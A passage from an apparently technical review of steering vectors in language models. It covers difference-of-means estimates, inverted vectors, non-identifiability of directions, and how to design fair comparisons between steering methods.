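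The choice of contrast may explain much of this. The two sets differ in whether the entity exists, not in whether the model refuses, so the vector estimates something like unfamiliarity. Contrasting refused questions with questions that got fabricated answers would be a more direct way to find a vector that controls refusal. The real and invented names also differ before the first layer runs, and the length of a name's input embedding alone identified invented entities with 83% accuracy. Such extra differences can make detection easier and steering worse. For example, the concept and an artefact may both help to separate the texts, but if adding the concept raises a refusal score by 1 and adding the artefact lowers it by 2, adding both lowers it by 1.

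Galeone and colleagues also rotated a detection direction, built from the model's output weights, 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on 30 questions about subtler inventions, such as a made-up treaty, and caused one false refusal on 55 real questions. This test didn't include the unrotated direction, so it isn't clear how much the rotation contributed. In a smaller test that compared the two, the model refused 17 of 20 questions with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

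A behaviour can be easy to steer even when its difference of means has a low cosine with the control direction. For the choice between plain JSON and JSON inside a code block, one direction from the output weights both detected the format and controlled it completely, although the difference of means for format was also nearly perpendicular to that direction.

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) looked for inverted vectors, which consistently have the opposite of the intended effect. They computed differences of means from the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, for five concepts including corrigibility and truthfulness. They then steered the heads that detected each concept well. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they selected three inverted vectors and tested them on new questions.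 One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had a detection score of 0.97, but increasing its strength steadily reduced the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers.

To recognise such vectors without generating text, they steered one head and measured whether the concept became more or less present in later heads. The sign of the average change correctly classified 82% of 90 vectors, half of which were inverted. They then applied this check to Inference-Time Intervention, which steers many heads at once. Reversing the vectors with a negative average change improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions all used Qwen.

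Torop and colleagues searched for inverted vectors, so their 45 examples don't show how common such vectors are. They also steered the outputs of attention heads, and steering the residual stream may work differently. Still, noise can't explain a consistent reversal, and a more accurate estimate of an inverted direction would steer the model the wrong way more reliably.

### Different vectors with the same effect

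Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is unique either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of a steering vector $v$ on the model's output scores $o$ by

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and the matrix $J$ contains the response of every output score to every activation coordinate. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$, and so does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$.

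Such a $v_0$ exists only if the rank of $J$ is lower than the number of activation coordinates. This isn't guaranteed, since a model usually has many more output scores than coordinates. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so the same $v_0$ would have to work for every prompt. A weaker version of the argument requires only directions with very little effect on the output, which more plausibly exist.

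Venkatesh and Kurapath computed differences of means for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model, using 50 pairs per trait. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each one. On average, this changed trait ratings by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they count as negligible. The importance of this result depends on the length of the original vector. If that length were 10, the new vector would have a cosine of 0.995 with the old one, and we would expect hardly any change.

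They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but ratings of the steered outputs never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The ratings could be similar because both vectors worked or because neither had much effect. Weak effects could explain the similarity even for sentiment in Llama, where the vectors partly opposed each other (cosine −0.54). Comparing each vector's outputs with those of the unsteered model would distinguish these explanations.

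The mathematical argument still implies that steering experiments can at best identify a set of vectors with similar effects, not a single "true direction". The average shift $\mu$, however, is a single vector once a researcher has chosen the model, layer, token position and two kinds of text. Denoising can bring an estimate closer to $\mu$, but it can't show that the model uses only $\mu$, and a vector far from $\mu$ may steer just as well.

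### Designing a fair comparison

A correction can outperform the plain difference of means only because it had more data or more tuning. Every method should therefore get the same labelled examples, including those used for tuning. If a correction uses 100 pairs to compute a vector and 50 to choose a threshold, the plain difference of means should get all 150 pairs.

Evaluations should also test the plain average at several larger sample sizes. In the running example, suppose a correction raises the cosine at 100 pairs from 0.89 to 0.94. The plain average reaches 0.94 with about 190 pairs, so the correction helps as much as 90 extra pairs, which may be easier to generate than the correction is to apply. If the correction still scores higher once more data no longer improves the plain average, it has done something other than reduce noise. It may have removed an artefact or found a direction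 that suits that measure better.

Each vector needs its own steering strength, since corrections change its length as well as its direction. Comparing steering effects is most informative when the side effects are equal. With few test prompts, repeated cross-validation makes the choice of strength depend less on luck. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions for each latent. They split the instructions into quarters in ten different ways. For each quarter, they chose the strength that worked best on the other three and scored it on that quarter.

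The final test needs data that was not used to compute the vector or choose its settings. In Braun's thesis, discriminant analysis completely separated the two classes even in example datasets that were difficult to steer, and logistic regression left only a little overlap. But Braun measured this on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers. With so few points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate the classes just as well when the labels are random, so the result doesn't show how well either method would detect the classes in new data.

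Researchers should repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning, on several samples that don't overlap, and compare the methods within each sample. A dataset of 1,000 pairs provides fewer than ten samples of 100, because some pairs must be kept for testing. If the samples were much smaller, noise would hide real differences between the methods, as Braun and colleagues note for comparisons of prompt types.

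The number of concepts also affects how reliably a study can compare two methods. Suppose the gap between their scores varies across concepts with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the AxBench scale. The average gap then has a standard error of 0.12 with six concepts and 0.013 with 500. On AxBench, the gap between the difference of means and autoencoder latents was 0.074, which a study of six concepts would probably miss.

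At least one test set should also separate the concept from any suspected artefact. Otherwise, a direction that contains the artefact can score best on every measure.
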